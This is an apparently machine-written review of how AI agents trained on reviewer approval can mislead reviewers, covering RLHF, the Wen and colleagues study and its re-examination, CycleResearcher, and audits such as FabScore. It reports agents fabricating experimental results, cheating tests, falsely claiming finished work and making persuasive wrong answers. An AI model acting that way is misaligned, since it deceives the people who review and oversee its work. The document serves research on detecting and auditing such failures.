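# Checks on AI agents trained to satisfy reviewers: replication, held-out experts, AI critics and changing scrutiny

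## How an agent can win over reviewers without being right

A reviewer-optimized agent is an AI system that developers have trained or selected to score well with particular reviewers, who may be people or other AI models. Most chat assistants fit this description to some degree, as do a growing number of systems that propose research ideas, plan experiments or write scientific papers. Reviews are convenient to train on because a reviewer can give a verdict on almost any work, even when nobody has an answer key. But reviewers make mistakes, so an agent can raise its scores either by doing better work or by making errors that its reviewers tend to miss, and the scores may look the same in both cases.

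### Training on ratings

The usual way to train a model on reviews is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The main early reference in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) is a 2017 experiment in which a program learned to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of its play. OpenAI used RLHF to train the instruction-following language model InstructGPT in 2022, and ChatGPT soon afterwards. RLHF is now one of several stages in training leading models.

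Training starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. People rate its outputs, most often by choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt; for InstructGPT they did this on about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these ratings by assigning a single number to each output, given its prompt. In the last stage, developers train the original model, now called the policy. The policy writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. No person needs to read anything during this stage, so it is cheap enough to run at scale.

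In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is the policy's output, and r(x, y) is the rating that the reward model predicts. The KL term measures how far the policy has drifted from π_ref, the model it started as, and the constant β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. The penalty is included because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", and a policy optimized for it without restraint ends up producing text that scores well even though it reads badly. The dependence on whether y is correct comes only through r, and only so far as the raters noticed correctness and the reward model learned to predict what they noticed.

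### Three kinds of reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that are often conflated under the word "reward". The oracle reward is true quality, such as whether an answer is correct, and establishing it usually takes experts with no time limit. The human reward is the verdict of an individual reviewer who has a few minutes (three to ten in the paper's experiments). The training reward is an automatic stand-in for that reviewer, and the policy is optimised only for this reward.

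In a programming experiment, Wen and colleagues had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they first watched how their reviewers worked. The reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the training reward went to any program that passed the two easiest of its official tests. True correctness meant passing all of them, 34 on average. The two-test reward correlated with the reviewers' verdicts at 0.59, almost as closely as one reviewer's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), while true correctness correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore imitated the reviewers well, but it also gave the full reward to a program that passed two easy tests and failed all the others.

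Reward hacking means raising the training reward without making the improvement it is meant to measure. Some reward hacking exploits differences between the training reward and the reviewer's judgement. Wen and colleagues cite an earlier summarisation model that learned to score well on an automatic measure of word overlap by writing barely readable summaries. Such failures do limited harm, since anyone who looks at the output will reject it. Errors that exploit differences between the reviewer's judgement and the truth are worse, because the reviewer will approve them. A policy can learn to exploit human reviewers without observing them directly, because the reward model learns from people and picks up their weaknesses. If confident rhetoric sways the raters, the reward model will score it highly, and a policy that learns to produce it will sway the next human reader as well.

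### How research agents come to be trained this way

For mathematics and code, developers can often do without reviewers by rewarding answers that match a known solution or pass a checker. This is seldom possible for research outside formal proof. Running the experiments is slow and expensive, so *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) rewards research plans for meeting a list of written criteria, while *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li et al., 2026) rewards research ideas that a model trained on citation counts prefers.

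Other work follows the RLHF recipe closely. In *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two doctoral researchers each scored 2,000 machine-written research ideas on a five-point scale, and three language models rated the same ideas. *TIGER* trained a separate reward model on each rater's scores, then used it to train a separate idea-writing policy with no further input from the rater. On requests outside their training data, the two researchers' reward models ranked pairs of ideas as that researcher had 77% and 80% of the time. That is respectable for a matter of taste, but the policies still learn from a reward that ranks about one pair in four or five wrongly.

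Gu and colleagues warn that such a policy may earn reward for polished descriptions, repackaged literature or unsupported claims of completed experiments. To guard against this, they have one model rewrite each idea in neutral language before scoring and another subtract points for faults such as misrepresenting earlier work. They tested the second safeguard on the policy built for GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the language-model raters. When they trained that policy on Terra's predicted taste with only format and length penalties, Terra preferred the full version's ideas in 69 of 76 comparisons. This suggests that the training reward no longer matched Terra's preferences.

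The clearest example for whole papers is *CycleResearcher*, by Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024). It consists of two models. CycleReviewer, the reward model, learned from the reviews of some 4,200 papers submitted to the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. Given a manuscript, it writes several simulated reviews and averages their scores on a scale from 1 to 10. CycleResearcher, the policy, first learned to write papers by imitating about 12,700 accepted ones. After that, the training ran as a loop:

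1. The policy receives the reference list of a recent paper and writes three different manuscripts from it.
2. CycleReviewer scores all three.
3. The highest- and lowest-scoring manuscripts form a pair, and training makes the policy more likely to write text like the first and less likely to write text like the second.
4. The updated policy writes new manuscripts, and the next round begins.

*Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of automated reviewing, describes this as a closed loop of research, review and refinement. But the loop included no experiments. Weng and colleagues openly state that they required the policy to fabricate its experimental results to speed up training. CycleReviewer scored these results as it would any others, so the loop could have taught the policy how to present results, but not to report true ones.

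CycleReviewer was a good reviewer of human-written papers by the usual measure. Its scores differed from the average of a paper's other reviewers by 0.92 points, compared with 1.16 for a single human reviewer. The training loop raised the average score CycleReviewer gave to manuscripts from the smallest version of the policy from 5.12 to 5.36. A sample of human preprints averaged 5.24, and accepted conference papers averaged 5.69. Selection raised scores far more than training did. When Weng and colleagues generated 100 manuscripts at a time and kept the one CycleReviewer scored highest, the average rose to 7.02, well above that of the accepted papers.

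Three human experts then read ten papers each, chosen in this way, and scored them under the conference's own review guidelines. The average was 4.8, compared with 5.5 for real submissions to the conference. Part of the drop from 7.02 may only mean that the experts were stricter than CycleReviewer. Papers from AI Scientist, an older system that nobody had optimised against CycleReviewer, allow a rough correction. They averaged 4.3 from CycleReviewer and 3.6 from the experts, a gap of 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for the selected CycleResearcher papers. The samples are small and the two sets of AI Scientist papers may not be the same, so the figures are better evidence that the gap is larger for the selected papers than of how much larger it is. A larger gap is expected, because any reviewer's score is part quality and part error, and picking the top score out of 100 favours manuscripts on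 which the error happens to be large and positive.

Weng and colleagues acknowledge that this risk also arises in training. Their reward model stays fixed while the policy changes, so the policy may learn to rely on surface features of writing or on patterns that the reward model scores too highly.

### What approval hides

An agent's approval rate can rise without its outputs becoming more correct, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong, and its reviewers accept every right output and catch 80% of the wrong ones. They accept 800 right outputs and 40 wrong ones, so the approval rate is 84%, and 4.8% of the accepted outputs are wrong. Now suppose that training on approval leaves the number of errors unchanged but shifts them to kinds that the reviewers catch only 30% of the time. The reviewers' false positive rate, the share of wrong outputs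 that they accept, rises from 20% to 70%. The last column of the table adds a third case, in which the agent makes fewer errors and the remaining ones are as easy to catch as before.

| | Before training | Errors become harder to spot | Errors become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs | 800 | 800 | 925 |
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 200 | 75 |
| Wrong outputs caught | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 40 | 140 | 15 |
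| Approval | 84% | 94% | 94% |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 4.8% | 14.9% | 1.6% |

Both kinds of training raise approval to 94%. In the middle column, the agent is still right 80% of the time, but accepted outputs are wrong about three times as often as before. In the last column, they are wrong a third as often as before. Approval equals c + (1 − c)f, where c is the share of right outputs and f is the false positive rate, so the approval rate alone can't determine both c and f. Someone has to find out independently which accepted outputs are wrong.

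On average, a right output earns a reward of 1, an easily spotted error 0.2 and a hard-to-spot error 0.7. Turning an easily spotted error into a right output therefore gains 0.8, while turning it into a hard-to-spot error gains 0.5. Training on approval still favours right outputs wherever the policy can produce them. When a problem is too hard for the policy to get right, it can still earn more reward by giving a more plausible wrong answer. This gain exists only because reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others.

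An agent can win over reviewers without intending to deceive them. Training makes outputs that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for the score. If raters accept wrong answers more often when a tidy argument supports them, tidy arguments for wrong answers become more common. Wen and colleagues study this case, in which nothing in the reward, data or prompts steers the model towards misleading anyone. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute apply the argument to research agents in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. They expect even an agent with no hidden goal to produce compelling but mistaken research, because its errors will be concentrated where human reviewers are least likely to catch them.

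### Four checks

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which fall into four groups.

- **Repeating or auditing results.** Running the original code and data again (reproduction), or testing the claim with a new implementation, new data or a new team (replication), is meant to close the gap between work that looks correct and work that is.
- **Held-out evaluators.** People or models whose judgements played no part in training or selecting the agent are meant to expose the gap between pleasing particular reviewers and satisfying competent reviewers in general.
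- **AI critics.** A model that points out flaws in another model's output is meant to narrow the gap between what a reviewer notices in a few minutes and what an expert would find with unlimited time.
- **Changing scrutiny.** Updating the reward model, rotating the reviewers or varying how closely they look is meant to close the gap that widens as a policy adapts to a reviewer who stays the same.

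## Evidence that training on approval misleads reviewers

In principle, training on approval can leave an agent with errors that are harder to catch. Bowkis and colleagues make the fullest argument that this will happen to research agents. Wen and colleagues ran the main experiment on human reviewers and found that training made wrong answers more convincing. But three researchers later went through the experiment's code and found faults that limit what it shows about ordinary RLHF.

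### Why research agents may make errors that are hard to find

Bowkis and colleagues consider agents that do alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. In the plan they examine, each generation of agents helps produce the evidence on whether the next generation is safe to deploy. Researchers combine this evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new agent is not secretly pursuing its own goals. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research have no such goals, but argue that the assessment could still be both convincing and wrong.

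Their argument rests on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A task is fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, and hard to supervise if human judgement of the results is systematically flawed. Spotting a bus in a photograph is fuzzy but easy to supervise. Judging what an experiment on a small, deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a far more capable one is much harder to supervise. Work that looks mechanical can also require such judgements. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to set up the tests and how to present the results.

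Human researchers make errors of judgement on such tasks too, so the argument depends on an agent's errors being harder to find. One reason to expect this is that training on approval favours the errors that reviewers miss. Human researchers also write to persuade reviewers, but Bowkis and colleagues expect approval to shape an agent's work more strongly than a human's.

They also expect agents to make mistakes that humans rarely would. For example, an agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file named "scheming_test.py", where the model under test could see the name and infer that it was being tested. A reviewer might not think to check for this, because a human researcher would be unlikely to do it. Subtler leaks are also possible, because language models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from clues that people overlook.

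Agents that share weights, training data and a reward model are likely to share mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each offer evidence that a new agent is safe. To put numbers on the example, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same theory of how agents behave, and that theory has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully and still be far too confident that the agent is safe.

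Science often recovers from shared mistakes. Physicists long believed that light travelled through an ether, and gave up the idea after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's work of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues point out that such correction works less well in fields where hypotheses are hard to test, such as psychology. In alignment research it may also come too late, because deploying a dangerous system could be what exposes the mistake. This last concern does not apply to most other research. If an agent makes a persuasive error about a new battery material, the error may waste a good deal of money, but researchers will eventually discover it when the battery doesn't work.

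### Why reviewers may cope

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic whom Bowkis and colleagues thank for reviewing their paper, is more hopeful. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that much alignment research does not depend on a reviewer's taste because researchers can measure progress. For instance, when a weaker model supervises a stronger one, they can measure how much of the stronger model's full ability the supervision brings out. To assess its production models, Anthropic has one model try to provoke bad behaviour and another grade the result. An agent can work to improve such measures without a person approving each idea.

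Where no good measure exists, Leike suggests that agents could make up for poor research taste by trying many things. People or models would then filter the findings, and agents would replicate the most interesting ones many times. He also expects researchers to be able to understand the work of a human-level alignment research agent, since it is in their own field. In his view, they only need to build an agent that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They can then leave the harder problem of supervising a superintelligence to that agent.

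Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives a related reason for optimism. Much alignment research is experimental and looks to him like normal science, which people have a fairly good record of evaluating. He is less confident about conceptual research, where people evaluate ideas mainly by thinking about them, but he expects that agents doing experimental work could help with it.

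These replies are convincing where an experiment can contradict the agent, but less so on the question of what the experiment means. A good score from an automated auditor shows that a model behaved well in the situations the auditor tried, and someone still has to judge whether it would behave well elsewhere. Replication also helps less if the same model does it every time, since it may repeat its own mistake. A single new instruction may correct a mistake shared by every copy of the agent, but only after a person has noticed it. Leike concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for a good part of 2025.

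How often reviewers miss such errors, and whether training makes them miss more, are questions that an experiment can address.

### The experiment by Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues chose two tasks for which they could establish the right answers without relying on their reviewers. The first used questions from a dataset called QuALITY. Each question was about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which answer was right, and the other option was the incorrect answer that had attracted the most votes. In the second task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems from a dataset called APPS.

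Both policies were small models with about seven billion parameters. After teaching them to imitate example answers, Wen and colleagues trained them further with reinforcement learning, in three versions:

- **Questions with a task-specific reward.** The reward model learned from people's verdicts on answers and supporting arguments. Khan and colleagues had collected these verdicts for a 2024 study of debate between AI models, in which the judges had no time limit.
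- **Questions with a general reward.** The reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter their own prompts and pick the better of two models' responses.
- **Programs.** The policy earned the reward if its program passed the two easiest official tests.

Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork judged the answers to the questions, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The groups began with 45 and 20 people, but those who did poorly or carelessly in a trial phase were dropped. The question evaluators had three minutes for each answer and could consult the passage. The programming evaluators had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own inputs. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after the training.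 They judged outputs from both models on 250 questions and 250 programming problems.

In the general-reward version, the reward model was trained on the preferences of Arena visitors, and the evaluators were a separate, held-out group. If training on the visitors' approval still misled the evaluators, the two groups presumably shared some weaknesses.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
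|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Share of verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three versions, while correctness hardly improved. After training with the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase in that rate cannot be due to a change in which questions the model failed.

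Error rates rose for most evaluators, so a few gullible ones could not have produced these results on their own. The share was 71% and 76% in the two question-answering versions and 90% in the programming version, though that last figure is only nine people out of ten. The evaluators also tried at least as hard. Those in the question-answering versions used their full three minutes in both cases, and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

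The evaluators' comments suggest that both the original and the trained policy made up evidence, but that the trained policy's evidence was more relevant and included convincing statistics. The trained policy also picked out passages that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it was less likely to start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Its wrong programs contained fewer of the mistakes that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, a program written after training passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the official ones. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests, but the evaluator found its error easily because the program was more clearly structured.

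As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge a subset of 160 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than it had with the faulty rewards. This suggests that those rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the effect. But the control did not use the reward models, so it could not test whether they had enough information to recognise a right answer.

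Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading outputs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers deliberately trained to write flawed programs whenever a hidden trigger appeared. The probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. Methods for detecting deliberate deception may therefore fail on errors that became persuasive without anyone intending it.

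### Faults in the question-answering experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on this work. They first reran the automated part of the general-reward experiment and got much the same result, with training reward rising while accuracy fell slightly. They then noticed that each of their trained policies favored one answer, either A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had released chose B for 88.5% of questions. This led Chandna and colleagues to examine the code, where they found two problems.

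The first problem was that the policy saw only a fragment of each story, because the code cut the text after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions of each story and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to answer the question. GPT-4o judged that 88.6% of the shortened stories in the training set and 86.4% in the validation set did not. It was a reasonable judge, since it answered 95% and 92% of the questions correctly when it had the whole story. The policy therefore had to guess the answers to most questions and could only make its guesses sound good.

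The second problem was that the reward model was not given the story in either question-answering version. It received only the question, the two options, and the policy's answer and argument. It could therefore reward an argument for sounding right, but it could not check quotations or detect invented facts. The human evaluators did have the story.

Chandna and colleagues say that the original paper mentions neither choice. An appendix omits the story from its list of the reward model's inputs, but it also omits the story from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it. A reader could hardly have worked out from this list what each model received.

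They then repeated the general-reward experiment, this time giving both models the full story, replacing Llama-2-7B with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, which can take in much longer texts, and rewriting the prompts. The new prompts had the policy explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and described a system for marking which quotations matched the story word for word, which should make invented evidence easier to penalise. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with a change from about 52% to about 50% in the original experiment.

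Chandna and colleagues had changed several things at once, so they ran one more version. They kept the newer model and new prompts, but shortened the policy's stories and withheld them from the reward model, as in the original.

| Version | Model and prompts | Story | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Old | Fragment for the policy, none for the reward model | About 50% |
| All changes | New | Complete for both | 72% |
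| Story removed again | New | Fragment for the policy, none for the reward model | Little better than chance |

The last two rows show that access to the story made a large difference to what the policy could learn. But accuracy did not fall in the last version as it had in the original, so there was no reward hacking as Chandna and colleagues define it, with the training reward rising while accuracy falls. Missing text alone therefore does not explain the original result. The older model, the older prompts or both must have contributed, but Chandna and colleagues did not test these separately. Their results contradict their summary, which attributes the reward hacking "entirely" to the two problems with the story.

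Their definition is also rather narrow, since it leaves out a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays near chance. The reward appears to have risen in this version too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so it is unknown whether people would have found the resulting arguments more convincing.

The rerun shows that RLHF can greatly improve correctness on this task when the models have the information they need. The successful version also lacks a human study, however, so it does not show what happens to the false positive rate, which was the most worrying part of the original finding. Its policy is right 72% of the time, but its remaining wrong answers could have become more or less persuasive during training.

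Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three versions. Each run with full stories took eight high-end graphics processors about three days, and their budget was small. They expect the task-specific version to have the same problems. This seems likely because its reward model did not see the story even while learning from human verdicts.

Chandna and colleagues found milder faults in the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the policy to write dense, unreadable programs. But the reward came from running the programs, so it did not depend on how convincing they looked. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect. The programming result is therefore the stronger part of the original evidence, although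 it is based on ten evaluators and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

### The authors' reply

In a response published with an online version of the re-examination, the original authors say that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They describe the experiment as a model organism, a system that researchers build with a known fault to study its effects. They had not prompted the policy to deceive anyone, trained it on examples of deception or rewarded deception as such. They argue that behaviour is not intentional just because it results from a reward the policy can exploit, and that the effect on people counts as unintended because the flaws in their rewards differed enough from the weaknesses of real evaluators.

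They also defend the set-up as realistic. They say that common training software shortens long texts, and that many companies may be unable to afford to train on full documents, even if the leading laboratories can. They withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have too little time to check a long article.

The reply is fair about intent, since the policy was never instructed to mislead people. It is less convincing about realism, because a hurried reviewer with the passage at hand can still look up a suspicious quotation, whereas a reward model without the passage cannot. Chandna and colleagues add that the judges in the earlier debate research had help that this reward model lacked, including a tool that verified quotations. Calling the experiment a model organism also conflicts somewhat with the original paper's claim to study what "naturally emerges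 from standard, innocuous practices". The authors accept that intent is a matter of degree and that people may disagree about where to draw the line.

### How well established the problem is

The two studies support the conclusion that a policy trained on feedback from annotators, the people developers recruit to rate outputs, can learn to mislead people if its reward does not separate right answers from wrong ones, or does so only through a few easy tests. It remains unclear how much this happens when the reward model has all the relevant information. Chandna and colleagues consider the risk plausible, especially for future models, but think that faults in the experiment probably inflated the reported effects considerably. That seems right for the question-answering results. On hard research tasks, however, reviewers may lack the information to tell right from wrong even without a coding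 mistake, and the faulty experiment may resemble those tasks more than its critics allow.

The case is different for users, who rate responses in their own conversations and have no particular duty to check them. In the published re-examination, Chandna and colleagues say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people, though they give no figures. The best-known incident is probably OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that flattered its users. Flattery shows that systems can learn to please people at the expense of quality, but it is easier to notice than a subtle error in a proof or a program. Chatbot Arena votes fall in between, since they come from visitors judging answers to their own prompts.

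The evidence for research agents is mostly indirect. The experiments above used short questions and small programs, and none of the policies planned a study or analysed its results. CycleResearcher, the paper-writing policy of Weng and colleagues, comes closer to a direct test, but most of the rise in its scores came from selection rather than training, and it invented its experimental results.

More recent observations show that agents' work can look better than it is. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests of two models from spring 2026 on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished. They also cite convincing but false mathematical proofs, but acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

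Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar problem with AI models that review other models' work. On very hard tasks, how good the work looked to these reviewers was often a poor guide to actual progress, partly because runs that cheated and exaggerated achieved less but looked better. The reviewers missed much less cheating when their instructions told them to look for it and described what it might look like. The author had not seen Anthropic's models tell direct and obviously intentional lies, but the models' reports could still be extremely misleading. This is close to what Bowkis and colleagues predict for agents without hidden goals. But developers had trained these general-purpose models in many ways, including on automatic tests, so the observations cannot show how much of the problem comes from training on reviewers' approval.

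## Checking reported results against code and logs

Reviewers of a scientific paper usually see little besides the paper. When an AI agent did the work, they can also ask for its code, result files and logs, and check the paper against them. The easiest check is reproduction, which means running the original code again. Reproduction tests less than replication because it repeats any mistake in the original code, but it can expose numbers that never came from the experiment described.

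### From a claim to a verdict

Chen, Zhao and colleagues, in *FABSCORE*, automated this check for machine-learning papers. Their method gives a paper and its code to a coding agent, which works in four stages:

1. It lists every numerical result in the tables and the results section, together with the label of each figure. Each item is one claim. Settings such as the number of training rounds don't count, because the researcher chose them.
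2. It reads the code and any saved logs. Some claims get a verdict at this stage, for instance because a log already contradicts the reported number.
3. It runs the relevant code for the claims that remain.
4. It gives each claim one of six verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Verified | The code or its output supports the claim |
| Data fabrication | The code uses different data from the data the paper describes |
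| Experiment fabrication | The code follows a different procedure |
| Result fabrication | The reported number differs from the one the code produces |
| No code files | The agent finds no relevant code |
| Insufficient evidence | Some relevant code exists, but it does not settle the matter |

"Fabrication" here covers any such mismatch, intended or not. Wrong formulas or metrics accounted for 24% of the experiment fabrications and ordinary bugs for 3.5%. The largest group, 45%, involved replacing part of the experiment with simulated or hard-coded values. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5%, defined as the share of attempts that reached a goal, but its code set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise.

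Chen and colleagues applied FabScore to 144 AI-written papers containing 6,978 claims. FabScore verified 50.0% of the claims, labelled 21.2% as fabricated and could not reach a verdict on the other 28.8%. The papers came from three automated systems and from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. One of the systems was FARS, whose developers describe it in *FARS* (2026).

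| Source | Claims verified | Claims unsettled | Claims fabricated | Papers with a fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (30 papers) | 82.5% | 3.6% | 14% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (30) | 41.7% | 7.4% | 51% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted (27) | 19.8% | 68.5% | 12% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected (27) | 30.0% | 16.5% | 54% | 81.5% |
| FARS (30) | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |

Accepted conference papers had a much lower share of fabricated claims than rejected ones, partly because FabScore could settle so few of their claims. Among the claims it did settle, about 37% were fabricated in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones. Missing code therefore lowers a paper's fabrication rate by leaving claims unsettled. This would matter if developers rewarded agents in training for low fabrication rates, as Chen and colleagues suggest. An agent could earn that reward either by running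 the experiments it describes or by leaving out the code, unless unsettled claims were also penalized.

Six researchers tested FabScore's accuracy by examining the fabrications it had found in 30 of the papers, with two researchers judging each fabrication. They confirmed 142 of 144 (98.6%) and agreed with FabScore about the type of fabrication in 119 of those 142 cases (83.8%). They could see FabScore's explanations while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree.

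Chen and colleagues did not look for fabrications that FabScore had missed, but there were probably many. They ran the method on the same papers with Codex as the coding agent instead of Claude Code. Codex raised more false alarms, but the researchers confirmed 270 of its 337 detections, nearly twice as many as Claude Code had found. They chose Claude Code for the full study because of its precision, so the overall rate of 21.2% is probably too low.

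### Reviewing a paper and reviewing its records

The Agents4Science papers had also received reviews from AI models, which mostly looked for problems in the text. These reviews raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 fabricated claims that FabScore found (13.8%), and about 10.2% of the experiment fabrications. This is unsurprising, since a paper can be consistent even when its code doesn't do what the paper describes.

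Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much the records help. They studied two systems that carry out research and write it up, Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2. Both worked on an invented task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the underlying models could not have seen the answers in training. Luo and colleagues tested for four failures:

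- **Choosing easy benchmarks.** They offered each system 20 datasets of varying difficulty, along with the best previous score on each. AI Scientist v2 took 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when it did not see the scores. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four datasets on the list.
- **Training on test data.** They flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in the test data, so a sound method should score no more than about 80% or 70%. They found no training on the test data, but both systems sometimes used a subset of the data or made up their own, and did not always disclose it. AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three such runs.
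- **Reporting only the flattering metric.** They found no evidence of this. But Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which metric the instructions listed first, and AI Scientist v2 sometimes used other metrics altogether.
- **Selecting on test results.** Both systems score their own candidate experiments and pursue the best. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores of five candidates, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that candidate before the reversal, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

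They then asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to detect these failures. For each failure, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had it.

| | Paper alone | Paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 51.4% | 74.0% |
| Flawed projects caught | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| Projects without the flaw wrongly flagged | 44.3% | 30.0% |

When given only the paper, the model did about as well as chance. Adding the records helped a great deal, but the model still raised many false alarms. If one project in ten had a given flaw, more than three-quarters of the model's warnings about it would be wrong. A newer model might well do better.

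The test was also easier than catching an agent that hides the evidence of what it did. Some of the failures were rare or absent in the real projects, so Luo and colleagues inserted them by hand. When they planted a leak of test data, for example, they changed the code and then edited the logs to match, so the logs accurately recorded the flaw.

A paper's text alone is sometimes enough to detect fabricated results. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026) presents a method that looks for mismatches between a table's wording and its numbers, and reports that it identifies papers with AI-fabricated tables at a high rate with few false alarms. The method could help select papers for closer checking, but it is less likely to flag a plausible table from an experiment that differs from the one described.

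### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

The studies above mostly examined older systems. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) tested nine recent agents on problems that nobody had yet solved. Ten scientists, most of them with current or former ties to US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers, in fields such as plasma physics and materials science. Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a description of what the follow-up had to achieve. It had no time limit and had to submit a paper, code and logs.

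A model judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission against detailed rubrics with three gates. The integrity gate covered, for example, whether the reported numbers traced to the logs and whether the method matched the code. The completeness gate checked whether the agent had submitted everything required, and the sufficiency gate checked whether the work met the scientist's standard. To pass a gate, a submission had to satisfy every item in it.

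None of the 135 submissions passed all three gates. Only 21 passed the integrity gate: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5. One of these was also complete, and no submission met the scientist's standard. Among the 114 that failed the integrity gate, 90 had a mismatch between paper and code, 85 gave numbers that contradicted the evidence, and 68 included false claims that work had been completed.

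The integrity gate is strict. Typical failures include a paper that reports 400 training rounds when the logs show 320, or ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. If passing 90% of the items were enough, 31 submissions would pass instead of 21, still all from the same three agents.

The judge could also be wrong. Lee and colleagues compared its verdicts with comments from the original scientists and found that they agreed on all 41 points about whether a paper had met its research goal. But the scientists were commenting on the papers' goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, and nobody had asked them to trace numbers through the logs, so this agreement is weak evidence that the integrity verdicts are right. The judge is also the same model as the highest-scoring agent, and language models sometimes favour text like their own.

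In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, grade 30 of the submissions on the same rubric. It passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge passed six. The two disagreed about eight submissions, and nobody has established which was right. The second judge was especially lenient towards agents from Anthropic, its own developer, but with so few submissions this could be chance. Both judges found the fewest faults in the OpenAI agents' work and the most in that of the open-weight agents, whose developers publish the models for anyone to run. The ranking of the developers therefore looks more reliable than the pass rate.

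### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked where the unsupported numbers in these papers came from. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand and set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, they traced 158 to the right result. Another 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and six had no source in the files. After correcting for their sampling method, they estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers are in the agent's files but belong to something else.

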